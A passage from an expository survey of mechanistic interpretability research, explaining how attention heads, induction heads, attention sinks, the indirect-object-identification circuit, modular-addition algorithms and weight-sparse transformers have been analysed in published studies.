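
*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) uses a spectral measure more modestly, to flag heads that seem specialised in any way, without labels or attribution gradients. Researchers can compute the measure on snapshots saved during training. A second step checks which flagged heads behave as a particular task would require, and a third ablates those heads and compares the damage with the damage from ablating random heads in the same layers. The paper does not claim that the measure alone can identify a task's circuit, or that a screen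 that works on one model will find the same circuit in another.

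## How do attention heads combine information from earlier positions?

An attention head is harder to trace than a neuron because its connections change with the text. An explanation of its output has to cover both why the head attended to a particular earlier position and what information it took from that position.

### Where a head looks and what it copies

Let xᵢ be the residual stream at position i. The head multiplies it by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value:

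qᵢ = W_Q xᵢ, kᵢ = W_K xᵢ, vᵢ = W_V xᵢ

To decide how much position i takes from position j, the head compares the query at i with the key at j. A function called softmax turns these scores into weights that sum to 1, and a fourth matrix, W_O, writes the weighted sum of the values back to the stream:

sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d

Aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₘ exp(sᵢₘ)

output at i = W_O Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ vⱼ

Here d is the number of entries in a query, often 64 or 128, and the sums run over all positions up to i.

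Suppose a head at the fourth position gives the four available positions scores of 4, 0, 0 and 0. The exponentials are 54.6, 1, 1 and 1, which add up to 57.6. The first position therefore gets a weight of 54.6/57.6, or about 0.95, and each of the others gets about 0.02. Because the weights always add up to 1, raising one position's score lowers the weights of the others. If the second score also rose to 4, the first position's weight would fall to 0.49.

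Elhage and colleagues merge the four matrices into two, leaving out √d, which only rescales the scores:

sᵢⱼ = xᵢᵀ W_QK xⱼ, where W_QK = W_QᵀW_K

output at i = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W_OV xⱼ, where W_OV = W_O W_V

The query-key (QK) circuit determines which positions the head attends to, and the output-value (OV) circuit determines what it copies from them. If W_OV turns the first position's stream into (2, 0) and each of the others into (0, 1), the head in the example adds about (1.9, 0.05) to the current stream.

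In a one-layer model without MLPs, this split lets researchers read a head's behaviour directly from its weights. The QK circuit scores each pair of an earlier token and a current token, and the OV circuit scores each pair of an earlier token and a predicted token. No part of the head scores all three tokens together, which causes a characteristic error. A head that raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise that of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues often found errors of this kind. They could look up any score, but a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens gives each circuit about 2.5 billion scores, too many for a person to take in.

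### How heads build on other heads

Heads in later layers read a stream that earlier heads have already changed. An earlier head's output can enter any of a later head's three inputs:

- **Q-composition.** It enters the query and changes what the later head looks for.
- **K-composition.** It enters the key and changes which positions match.
- **V-composition.** It enters the value and changes what the later head copies.

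Two heads linked by V-composition act like a single head, which Elhage and colleagues call a virtual attention head. Its attention pattern is the product of the two heads' patterns. If the earlier head, at position 5, gives position 2 a weight of 0.5, and the later head gives position 5 a weight of 0.8, information from position 2 arrives with a weight of 0.4. Two heads that each attend to the previous token can together carry information forward two tokens. GPT-2 Small, with 12 heads in each of 12 layers, has 9,504 possible pairs of heads in different layers. But in the two-layer model they studied most closely, removing all the paths through two heads had little effect on the loss. K-composition mattered much more there, because induction depends on it.

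### The induction mechanism

An induction head continues a sequence that has occurred before. If a text contains A followed by B, and later A again, the head raises the probability of B. A head in the first layer can't do this by matching tokens. Its query at the second A depends on A, and its key at B depends on B, so its score can't depend on which token came before B. The solution uses two heads in different layers:

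1. At B, a previous-token head attends one position back and writes into B's stream that the preceding token was A.
2. At the second A, the induction head forms a query from the current token, A. Its key at B now contains the preceding token, also A, so the two match and B gets a high score.
3. The induction head's OV circuit copies the identity of B to the current position and raises B's logit.

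With the text "Mrs Dursley thanked Mrs" and the same scores as before, in a different order, the induction head at the last position would behave like this:

| Position | Token | Preceding token, from the earlier head | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mrs | none | 0 | 0.02 |
| 2 | Dursley | Mrs | 4 | 0.95 |
| 3 | thanked | Dursley | 0 | 0.02 |
| 4 | Mrs | thanked | 0 | 0.02 |

The head copies "Dursley" as the likely next word. It doesn't attend to the first "Mrs", even though that word matches the current one.

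Elhage and colleagues tested this account on random tokens repeated three times, where knowledge of English doesn't help, and the heads still attended to the right positions. They also examined the weights. A matrix that matches or copies tokens should map each token's vector roughly to itself, which usually gives it positive eigenvalues. All the induction heads had strongly positive eigenvalues in both circuits. The group acknowledged that a matrix can have positive eigenvalues without copying every token, so this result supports the account but doesn't prove it. After correcting a software bug, they found that two of the induction heads also relied on a head that attends to the last several tokens, so the real circuit was more complicated than the two-head version.

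### Do induction heads explain in-context learning?

In-context learning is a model's ability to use earlier parts of a prompt to predict later parts better, without any change to its weights. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) proposed that induction heads account for most in-context learning in transformers of every size. In-context learning was measured as the difference between a model's average loss on the 50th token of a text and its average loss on the 500th.

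They followed 34 transformers through training. Between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, the difference rose abruptly from under 0.15 to about 0.4, then stayed there. A difference of 0.4 means the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability late in the text as early on. Induction heads formed in the same window. One-layer models, which can't form them, never gained much in-context learning. Predictions on the opening of *Harry Potter* also changed as expected if induction heads were responsible. The model got better at predicting the last token of the repeated phrase "The Dursleys". It got worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

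Two things that happen together in training may have a common cause, so Olsson and colleagues also changed the architecture. They let each head mix the key at a position with the key one position earlier:

new kⱼ = βkⱼ + (1 − β)kⱼ₋₁

where β is a number between 0 and 1 that the head learns. This gives the head the shifted key that normally requires a previous-token head. One-layer models now developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier. In small models without MLPs, ablating the induction heads removed almost all of it.

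The group rated its own evidence as follows:

| Claim | Small, attention only | Small, with MLPs | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads contribute to in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They account for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" has no ablations for its largest models. Instead, it shows that some heads that copy random sequences in a model with 13 billion parameters also match more abstract patterns. One attended to the corresponding words in a translation between English, French and German. Another put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines that followed the same template as the current line but used different words. These examples make a broader role for such heads plausible, but a few selected heads can't show how much of in-context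 learning this kind of head explains.

Later work confirmed the pattern in small models. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) describes a transformer that learned to label items from examples in its context. Its accuracy stayed near 50% while it chose at random between the two labels in those examples, then jumped to 99.99% as induction heads formed.

Researchers got a different result with larger models, partly because they began to measure something else. Many people use "in-context learning" to mean few-shot learning, where a prompt gives several examples of a task, such as pairs of opposites, and the model has to answer a new case. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) identified heads in the language model GPT-J whose outputs summarise such a task. Researchers call the sum of these heads' average outputs a function vector. Adding it to a model's residual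 stream makes the model perform the task without useful examples. Some of these heads were also induction heads, but others didn't behave like induction heads on repeated random tokens.

Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters (*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, 2025). To find function-vector heads, they shuffled the answers in a prompt's ten examples, replaced one head's output with its average on prompts with unshuffled answers, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. The top 2% of heads by this measure and the top 2% by induction score didn't overlap in seven models, and overlapped by only 5% to 15% in the rest. But function-vector heads had much higher induction scores than most other heads, so an experiment that ablates induction heads can easily ablate heads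 that do both.

Yin and Steinhardt ablated induction heads while keeping the top function-vector heads. In models with over a billion parameters, this reduced few-shot accuracy about as little as ablating random heads. Ablating function-vector heads while keeping the top induction heads reduced accuracy much more, and the gap grew with model size. On Olsson and colleagues' loss measure, however, induction heads mattered more in models with over 345 million parameters, though the difference shrank as models grew. The two groups' findings are mostly compatible, because induction heads help a model predict ordinary text that repeats itself, while few-shot tasks depend mainly on other heads.

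The comparison somewhat favours function-vector heads, because Yin and Steinhardt chose them for their effect on few-shot tasks but chose induction heads for their attention to random tokens. They tested the ablations on different tasks from those used for selection, which reduces this bias but doesn't remove it. The effect of ablating induction heads was small only when they kept the top function-vector heads in place, so it also depends on how they chose those heads. When they ablated induction heads without this exception, accuracy fell more than when they ablated random heads. Backup heads could also have hidden some of the effect.

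Induction may still matter for learning. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads started out with high induction scores, and Yin and Steinhardt saw no heads change in the opposite direction. They suggest that function-vector heads develop from the simpler induction mechanism, and propose testing this by removing induction heads during training. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes "symbolic induction heads", which continue abstract patterns rather than particular tokens, and finds that their outputs also act as function vectors. The boundary between the two kinds of head may therefore depend on how abstract a pattern can be and still count as induction.

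### Is attention an explanation?

A simpler use of attention is to present the words with the highest weights as the reasons for a prediction. Jain and Wallace challenged this in *Attention is not Explanation* (2019). They studied recurrent networks (an older design that reads text one word at a time) with a single attention layer on top. The weights correlated only weakly with other measures of a word's importance, such as gradients or the change in output after deleting the word. Jain and Wallace could also often find very different weights that left the prediction almost unchanged.

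Different attention weights can give the same result whenever several positions hold similar information. If "superb" and "delightful" each raise a film review's score by 1, weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give the same result as 0.1 and 0.9. This is common in recurrent networks because each position's vector already contains information from the words around it.

Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year in *Attention is not not Explanation* that Jain and Wallace had chosen the alternative weights separately for each example while keeping the rest of the network fixed, so no trained model had produced them. They also found that fixed, equal weights worked nearly as well as learned ones on some of the datasets, so those datasets couldn't show whether learned attention was informative. On others, a simpler model did better with the original weights than with weights from a model they had trained to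 attend differently. They argued that a second explanation doesn't make the first one wrong. I think Wiegreffe and Pinter showed that attention weights can contain useful information, but that Jain and Wallace were right that a high weight doesn't establish that a word caused the prediction.

Transformers add another difficulty, because information mixes across many layers. Abnar and Zuidema's attention rollout (2020) follows it by multiplying attention patterns from one layer to the next. In each layer, it averages the patterns of all the heads and gives half the total weight to the current position, to represent what stays in the residual stream:

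rollout = Âₗ … Â₂Â₁, where Â = ½A + ½I

A is the averaged pattern, I is the identity matrix, and l is the number of layers. In the "Mrs Dursley" example, suppose each layer has one head and the previous-token head also gives its target a weight of 0.95. Halving both weights and multiplying them gives the first "Mrs" a score of about 0.23 through "Dursley". That word mattered only because it directed the later head to "Dursley", but rollout treats it as content that moved to the final position. Rollout in effect treats all composition as V-composition, and it ignores the OV circuits and the MLPs.

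Elhage and colleagues make the same general point about induction. The induction head's attention pattern is informative, but anyone who looked only at patterns would misunderstand the previous-token head, whose output affects the prediction by changing another head's attention. Gradients can also be misleading here because the attention weight is saturated. Lowering the score of "Dursley" from 4 to 0 would cut its weight by 0.70, from 0.95 to 0.25, but the gradient at 4 predicts a drop of only 0.20.

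An attention pattern therefore shows only how much weight the head gives each position. The head's contribution from a position is that weight multiplied by the position's OV output. A position with a weight of 0.95 and an OV output of length 0.1 contributes a vector of length 0.095, which is smaller than the vector of length 0.5 from a position with a weight of 0.05 and an output of length 10. Even a large contribution may not matter if no later node uses it, and testing that requires ablation or patching.

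### Attention sinks

The gap between how much a head attends to a token and how much information it moves from that token is largest at attention sinks. These tokens, usually the first in the sequence, receive a lot of attention despite having little relevant content. Elhage and colleagues observed that when an induction head finds no earlier match, it attends to a special start token and does nothing.

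A head needs somewhere to put its attention when no token is relevant, because its weights must sum to 1. Suppose none of 1,000 positions is relevant and all have a score of 0. The head would then copy the average of all their values, which could be harmful noise. If the first token instead has a score of 10, it gets about 96% of the weight, and because its value vector is small, the head writes very little. When a relevant token appears with a score of 14, that token gets about 98% of the weight. The head therefore attends mostly to a relevant token if there is one, and otherwise to the first token.

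Xiao and colleagues named attention sinks in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023). They wanted models to process very long texts while keeping only recent tokens in memory, but found that predictions became much worse once the first tokens were removed. Keeping the first four tokens largely fixed this, and replacing them with line breaks worked almost as well, so their position mattered much more than their meaning. A map of raw attention weights can therefore make an irrelevant first word look like the most important one. Scaling each weight by the length of the value vector, as Elhage and colleagues did in their diagrams, removes most of this distortion.

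### Attributing attention to pairs of features

Knowing that a head attended to the right word, and that this mattered, doesn't explain why it attended there. Anthropic's earlier attribution graphs treated attention patterns as fixed, so a graph could show that a model had copied a name but not why it had chosen that name. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) explains the attention scores that produce these patterns.

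Their method, QK attribution, uses sparse autoencoders to write the residual stream at each position as a sum of features. Let aᵢ and uᵢ be the strength and direction of feature i at the query position, and bⱼ and vⱼ those of feature j at the key position. The score is bilinear, which means that it is linear in each stream when the other is fixed, so it splits into one term for every pair of features:

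score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢbⱼ(uᵢᵀ W_QK vⱼ) + terms for the biases and errors

The error terms cover what the autoencoders fail to reconstruct. The sum is exact for a standard attention layer, after allowing for any normalisation. Some common ways of encoding position make the matrix depend on the distance between tokens, so the sum has to be adjusted for them.

One example is a prompt for the commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku: "I always loved visiting Aunt Mary Sue. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt Mary". The model continues with "Sue". Kamath and colleagues found two separate reasons for the attention from the second "Mary" to "Sue", which made-up numbers can illustrate:

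| Feature at "Mary" (strength) | Feature at "Sue" (strength) | Interaction | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Mary" (2) | Token after "Mary" (3) | 0.5 | 3 |
| Name of an aunt or uncle (1) | Name of an aunt or uncle (2) | 0.5 | 1 |
| "Mary" (2) | Name of an aunt or uncle (2) | 0 | 0 |
| Name of an aunt or uncle (1) | Token after "Mary" (3) | 0 | 0 |

The total is 4. The first row is ordinary induction, and the second is a looser search for the name of a relative. Kamath and colleagues report that even this picture dramatically oversimplifies what happens, because several other pairs also contributed, including a general tendency to attend to names.

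In a simpler version of the prompt, with "Aunt Sally", they scaled down the "name of an aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", but only where the relevant heads read their keys. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. This required intervening on roughly 3% to 10% of all heads. When they held the attention patterns of the other heads fixed, they needed fewer than half as many, which suggests that later heads otherwise compensated for the intervention.

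QK attribution also showed how attention heads help the model answer "Yes" to "The color of a banana is yellow?" and "No" when the colour is "red". Some heads attended from the colour to "banana" when the two matched, and others when they clashed. Strengthening a "red" feature and weakening a "yellow" one in these heads' queries changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The researchers had expected the model to work out the banana's colour first and then compare, but they found no clear evidence of this. The same heads distinguished 18 + 5 = 23 from 18 + 6 = 23, apparently by detecting an interval of 5 instead of doing the addition.

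The weight on a position depends on the scores of all the other positions as well as its own, so a large score doesn't guarantee a large weight. QK attribution can break down the scores of the other positions, including features that lower them, but researchers still have to look for the important ones by hand. Parts of some explanations also end in error terms, as happened when the group tried to trace how the model produced the correct year for the end of the Second World War.

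*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) splits a head's query-key space into a few low-dimensional parts, each matching one kind of information. The paper reports parts for semantic categories and for binding, the linking of things that belong together.

### Heads with several jobs

An attribution for one prompt may not describe what a head does in general. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) built a tool for examining heads on a wide range of text and used it on the same Claude model. One head was already known to help measure the width of a line by attending from one line break to the previous one. The same head also linked the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776", and the pieces of long words, such as "interpret" and "ability". The three behaviours formed separate clusters in the head's queries,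 keys and outputs. Varying the year in a fixed prompt showed that the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986, which neither the attention patterns nor the feature attributions had revealed.

Unlike a neuron, a head can do several jobs without superposition. A neuron always writes along a single direction, so later nodes need input from other neurons to distinguish between its meanings. A head can write years along one direction and line breaks along another, so later nodes can read the two separately. Luger and colleagues haven't determined whether this head also involves superposition.

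Some heads seem to do unrelated jobs until one examines features instead of tokens. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, one head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the "a" in "we've had a real laugh". An earlier head had copied Zambian features to that "a" from the name of a Zambian charity. The attention therefore went from a country that didn't fit the passage to a position that carried information about the one that did. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" lowered the attention weight from 0.87 to 0.08. In 185 sentences that each listed four cities from a country and one foreign city, the head attended most from the country's name to the foreign city 98% of the time. But many of the head's other examples didn't clearly follow this rule, and the researchers consider their account partial.

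The opposite possibility is attention superposition, in which one behaviour is spread over several heads and none of them can be understood alone. Heads that cooperate on a task don't qualify if each has an understandable role. Researchers have produced forms of attention superposition in toy models. Luger and colleagues suspect that it also occurs in large language models, but they know of no confirmed example.

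### Sparse replacements for attention layers

If heads are poor units, a second model could find better ones, as sparse autoencoders and transcoders are meant to do for other parts of the network. In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) replace an attention layer with thousands of small heads, each of which writes along one direction and only a few of which are active at a time. They designed the method, called low-rank sparse attention (Lorsa), to separate behaviours that share a head or spread over several. They used it to find cleaner, more specific versions of known behaviours, including induction, attention to the first token, and successor heads, which continue sequences such as the days of the week.

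Luger and colleagues compare Lorsa with two other methods, which differ in where their attention patterns come from:

| Method | Attention pattern |
|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder on the attention output | Unchanged; the autoencoder only sees the result |
| Multi-token transcoder | A mixture of the original heads' patterns for each feature |
| Lorsa | New patterns, learned for groups of features |

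All three methods give each learned feature a single output direction. This helps separate a head's jobs when their outputs lie along different directions, but it works poorly for copying. A head that can repeat any of 50,000 tokens needs to write many different vectors, while each feature can only scale one vector. The methods therefore split general copying into many features, perhaps one for each token or group of tokens, although the rule "copy whatever came next" may be easier to understand as a whole.

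Luger and colleagues found another possible case in a head that helps answer multiple-choice questions. The head also operates in dialogue and sentiment classification. In each case, it seems to find content that the model has marked as relevant and copy it. The features differ between these tasks, but the head's key matrix maps them close together. The researchers' best guess is that this is one behaviour that needs many dimensions, but they couldn't describe it precisely enough to test.

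Researchers can already use Lorsa on a small model, Qwen3-1.7B. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) announced that Neuronpedia could generate circuit graphs for this model that show Lorsa features beside transcoder features. For each Lorsa feature, the site lists the pairs of query and key features that contributed most to its attention. Luger and colleagues recommend trying such methods first on a few early heads whose behaviour people already understand, because a wrong decomposition would be easier to notice there.

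## Which circuits have been worked out in detail?

Researchers have mapped only a few circuits in enough detail for others to follow each step from input to output. Nearly all of these circuits perform narrow tasks in small networks. In the most recent work, researchers trained the model differently to make its circuits easier to map.

### Curves and cars in an image model

Researchers read circuits in InceptionV1 directly from the weights. Olah's *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* compares an unexplained network to a program with variables such as "is_wheel" and "is_car" but no visible definitions. It divides the work into understanding the neurons correctly and then understanding the weights that connect them. The neurons come first because a weight from a neuron can't be interpreted until we know what that neuron represents.

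The car detector, a simple example, takes input from a small grid of neighbouring positions in the layer below, with a separate weight for every detector at every position. Olah and colleagues found that the weights for window detectors are positive at the top of the grid and negative at the bottom. The weights for wheel detectors are the reverse, and those for car-body detectors are positive mostly at the bottom. If every positive weight were 2 and every negative weight −1, a window above a wheel would add 4 to the neuron's input. A wheel above a window would subtract 2, so the neuron would stay off.

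The curve circuit involves a family of neurons. *Zoom In* explains how one curve detector gets its input from simpler detectors. *Curve Detectors* describes ten curve detectors in a single layer, which together cover every orientation. Changes in brightness, texture or colour have little effect on them. The ten are roughly rotated copies of each other, so their weights also follow a repeating pattern, and understanding the inputs of one gives a good idea of the inputs of the other nine.

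*Curve Circuits* (2021) describes how one researcher set the weights of the handmade curve detectors without looking at the originals. The group compared the handmade neurons with the natural ones on artificial curves of many sizes and angles. The two sets roughly matched, although the handmade neurons were less robust. This is good evidence that the proposed algorithm can detect curves, but artificial curves test only part of what the natural neurons do with photographs. Olah and colleagues didn't report a similar reconstruction of the car detector, so their account of it is based on the weights and on pictures of what each neuron detects.

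### Choosing between two names

Reading weights is much harder in a language model, where attention connects different positions in each sentence. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) therefore relied mainly on patching in *Interpretability in the Wild* to explain how GPT-2 Small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They called the task indirect object identification because the recipient of the drink is the indirect object.

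The test sentences came from 15 templates. Across 100,000 examples, the logit of the right name was on average 3.56 higher than that of the wrong one, which corresponds to the right name being about 35 times as probable. The right name had the higher logit in 99.3% of the examples.

Wang and colleagues started at the logits and used path patching to work backwards, taking replacement activations from sentences with three unrelated names. In the order in which the model runs, the circuit works like this:

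1. **Finding the repeated name.** At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and write its position into the residual stream. Induction heads supply similar information by attending to "went", the token after the first "John". They depend on previous-token heads to do this.
2. **Steering attention away from it.** At the final "to", S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) attend to the second "John" and copy the information about the repetition. Their output changes the queries of the name-mover heads.
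3. **Copying the other name.** The name-mover heads also act at "to". The changed queries lower their attention to "John", so they attend mainly to "Mary" and raise its logit.

Separate experiments support the different steps. On average, 0.59 of the name-mover heads' attention went to the right name. To test whether these heads copy names in general, the researchers took the residual stream at a name and multiplied it by each head's OV matrix. For name movers, the name was among the top five predicted tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. When the researchers patched the path from the S-inhibition heads to the name movers' queries, their attention shifted back towards the first "John".

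The S-inhibition heads pass on both the name to avoid, "John", and its position as the fourth word, but the position has the larger effect. Wang and colleagues separated the two by patching in the outputs of the duplicate-token and induction heads from altered sentences. Changing the position signal produced at least 88% of the drop in logit difference caused by patching the S-inhibition heads themselves. Changing the names but keeping their positions produced less than 8% of that drop.

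The full circuit has 26 heads:

| Heads | Number | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token, induction and previous-token | 9 | Find the repeated name |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Turn attention away from it |
| Name-mover | 3 | Copy the remaining name |
| Negative name-mover | 2 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name-mover | 8 | Copy the name if the name movers are missing |

When the researchers set every head outside the 26-head circuit to its average activation, the logit difference was 3.10, or 87% of the full model's. But they left all the MLP layers intact. The model can't do the task if every MLP layer after the first is ablated, so the 26 heads alone aren't enough. The circuit doesn't explain what those layers contribute.

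The 99.3% figure also measures only which of the two names the model ranks higher. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% accuracy for GPT-2 Small on the task, probably because the model sometimes prefers a word that is neither name, such as "the". The circuit explains how the model chooses between the names much better than it explains why the model predicts a name at all.

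### Backup heads and self-repair

Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads when they ablated all three name movers at once and the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads had taken over the copying. They picked the eight heads with the largest direct effect after the ablation and checked what they did in the intact model. Four already behaved much like name movers, two copied both names equally, one mostly attended to the first "John", and one seemed to copy the subjects of clauses.

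Like Nanda, the group suspected dropout, the random switching-off of connections during training. But dropout can't be the whole explanation, because McGrath and colleagues found in *The Hydra Effect* (2023) that later layers also compensated for an ablated attention layer in language models trained without it.

Some of the compensation may happen without backup heads. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, traced part of it to the final layer normalisation, where removing a head's output can shrink the divisor and so enlarge every remaining contribution. They also found that repair is usually incomplete and varies greatly between prompts.

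Backup heads make it hard to know when a circuit is complete. Wang and colleagues tested this by removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model. If the circuit included everything the model used, both logit differences should have fallen by about the same amount. They did when the researchers removed random heads or a whole class of heads. But when they searched for the most damaging combinations, some left the two logit differences up to 3.09 apart, almost as much as the circuit's entire score. The circuit must therefore leave out some of the ways the model chooses the name.

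The account did lead to a successful prediction. If the model chooses the name that hasn't been repeated, mentioning Mary again should make it more likely to choose the wrong name. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" lowered the logit difference to 1.23, and the wrong name scored higher than the right one 23% of the time. An extra sentence about John had no such effect. The researchers admit that someone could have thought of this trick without knowing the circuit. They also found that the S-inhibition heads attended to the extra "Mary", which their account doesn't cover.

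### Addition on a clock

In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Nanda and colleagues found an algorithm less obvious than the one for choosing a name, which most people could guess. They trained a one-layer transformer on modular addition, where numbers wrap around as on a clock (with 12 hours, 9 + 5 = 2). They used 113 numbers instead of 12, which gives 12,769 possible pairs, and trained the model on 30% of them. It first memorised these pairs and much later began to answer the others correctly too.

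The model turns each number into an angle. For a number a, the embedding contains cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number. The attention and MLP layers then combine the two inputs, a and b, in a way that matches the identities for the sum of two angles:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

Finally, the output layer gives each possible answer c a logit that contains

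cos(w(a + b − c))

A cosine is largest when its angle is zero or a whole number of turns, so the right answer gets the highest value.

On a 12-hour clock with k = 1, each hour is 30 degrees. The numbers 9 and 5 become 270 and 150 degrees, which add up to 420 degrees. Subtracting a full turn leaves 60 degrees, the angle for 2. The cosine is 1 for the answer 2 and 0.87 for the answer 3, so this frequency barely separates them. With k = 5, each step is 150 degrees, and the value for 3 falls to −0.87. Adding the two frequencies gives 2 for the right answer and 0 for its neighbour. The model that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely used five frequencies.

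The evidence for this circuit is unusually strong. The frequencies are visible in the weights and in the neuron activations. Removing any of the five frequencies from the logits made the model's predictions much worse, while removing all the others did no harm. The researchers also tracked the circuit as it formed gradually during training, while accuracy on new pairs was still poor. That accuracy jumped only as the model lost what it had memorised.

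The different circuits that Zhong and colleagues found for this task use two main algorithms, which they named in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023). The Clock is the one above. The Pizza averages the two points on the circle:

½(cos(wa) + cos(wb)) = cos(w(a − b)/2) · cos(w(a + b)/2)

The corresponding formula holds for the sines, so the average lies in the direction halfway between the two numbers, or exactly opposite. On the 12-hour clock with k = 1, the average of 9 and 5 points towards 7, and the average of 12 and 2 points towards 1. Both pairs add up to 2 on this clock, and 1 and 7 are at opposite ends of the same line. The network can treat the two ends alike by taking absolute values, which ReLU neurons can compute, and then read the answer from the line.

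The length of the average depends on the difference between a and b. For 9 and 5 it is 0.5, and for 12 and 6 it is 0, which leaves no direction for the network to use. A network that uses the Pizza therefore needs other frequencies when a and b are nearly opposite at one frequency. Zhong and colleagues also used this dependence to tell the algorithms apart, because the logit of the right answer varies with a − b in the Pizza but not in the Clock. Networks with fixed, equal attention used the Pizza, while those with ordinary attention tended to use the Clock. Some networks used several incomplete versions at once.

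Evidence from larger models is less complete. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied three models with 6 to 8 billion parameters. These models appear to represent a number as a point on a helix, which combines a line for the number's size with circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100. The researchers argue that the models add two numbers by combining their helices, much as the Clock algorithm does.

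Nikankin and colleagues reached a different conclusion in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024). They found neurons that each apply a crude rule, such as raising the logits of answers within a certain range or with a certain remainder. Many of these rules together usually produce the answer, though no single rule does. The two accounts may partly describe the same thing, since the response of a neuron that detects numbers ending in 5 repeats every 10, like one of the circles. Neither study explains every step from prompt to answer, whereas Nanda and colleagues nearly did for a model with one layer and one task.

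### Models trained to have small circuits

Ordinary training doesn't reward a model for being easy to understand. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models in which most weights had to be zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero, keeping fewer as training went on. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron could then read from and write to only a few channels (individual coordinates of the residual stream), so the model couldn't easily spread one concept over many channels.

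The OpenAI group trained these sparse models on Python code and tested them on 20 tasks, each with two possible completions. To find a circuit, they trained a mask over the nodes and replaced each excluded node's activation with its average. They looked for the smallest set of nodes that kept the task loss at 0.15, or a typical probability of about 86% for the right completion. At any given task loss, circuits from a sparse model were about one-sixteenth the size of those from an ordinary, dense model that predicted code equally well.

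The smallest circuit the researchers describe in full closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. It has 12 nodes and 9 connections, which together work in two steps:

- **Detection.** In the first MLP layer, one neuron becomes positive for either kind of opening quotation mark. Another becomes positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
- **Copying.** A head in a later layer uses the first neuron's output as its key, so the last token attends to the opening mark. It uses the second neuron's output as its value, whose sign determines which mark the model writes.

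These numbers aren't comparable with the 26 heads in GPT-2 Small because a node here is a much smaller unit, such as one neuron or one channel of a head, and each connection is a single weight. The four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and this circuit uses 9 of them.

A circuit that decides how many brackets should close a list led to a less obvious prediction. One head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the earlier tokens, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 40 tokens they give only 0.05. The model should therefore treat a long nested list as a flat one. The researchers found that the complete sparse model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. This is better evidence than a small circuit alone, because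 nobody had selected the circuit for its behaviour on long lists.

Gao and colleagues analysed three circuits by hand, choosing tasks that looked simple and spending about a day on each. They were confident about the string circuit but only partly explained how a model tracks a variable's type. Among models of the same size, sparser ones had smaller circuits but predicted code less well. A sparse model needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as a dense model of equal capability, both to train and to run. Making the models wider improved the trade-off between circuit size and capability, but the researchers struggled to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

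For this reason, they also tried using a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. They trained the two together with "bridges", small functions that translate one model's activations into the other's before every attention and MLP layer. The training objective was to reproduce the dense model's predictions even when a run switched from one model to the other partway through.

To test the bridges, the group took a string that opened with a double quotation mark and changed the sparse model's channel for the type of mark. When they translated the change into the dense model's activations, the dense model's probability of writing a single mark rose steeply. A similar test on whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. These results show that some features carry over between the models, but not that the dense model uses the same circuit.

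Later work has supported some of these results and raised doubts about others. *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a replication from February 2026, found smaller circuits in sparse models on two of three language tasks and a weaker advantage on the third. It also found that the pruning method could produce a circuit of about 30 nodes for a nonsense task, in which "is" had to follow male names and "when" female ones. A circuit may therefore be small and score well partly because of the pruning method.

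Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoided choosing tasks by examining single weights. They set a weight to zero, found the tokens whose predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short program that describes when the weight matters. They then restored the weight only where the description applied, and in another run only where it didn't:

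score = min(damage repaired where it applies, 1 − damage repaired elsewhere)

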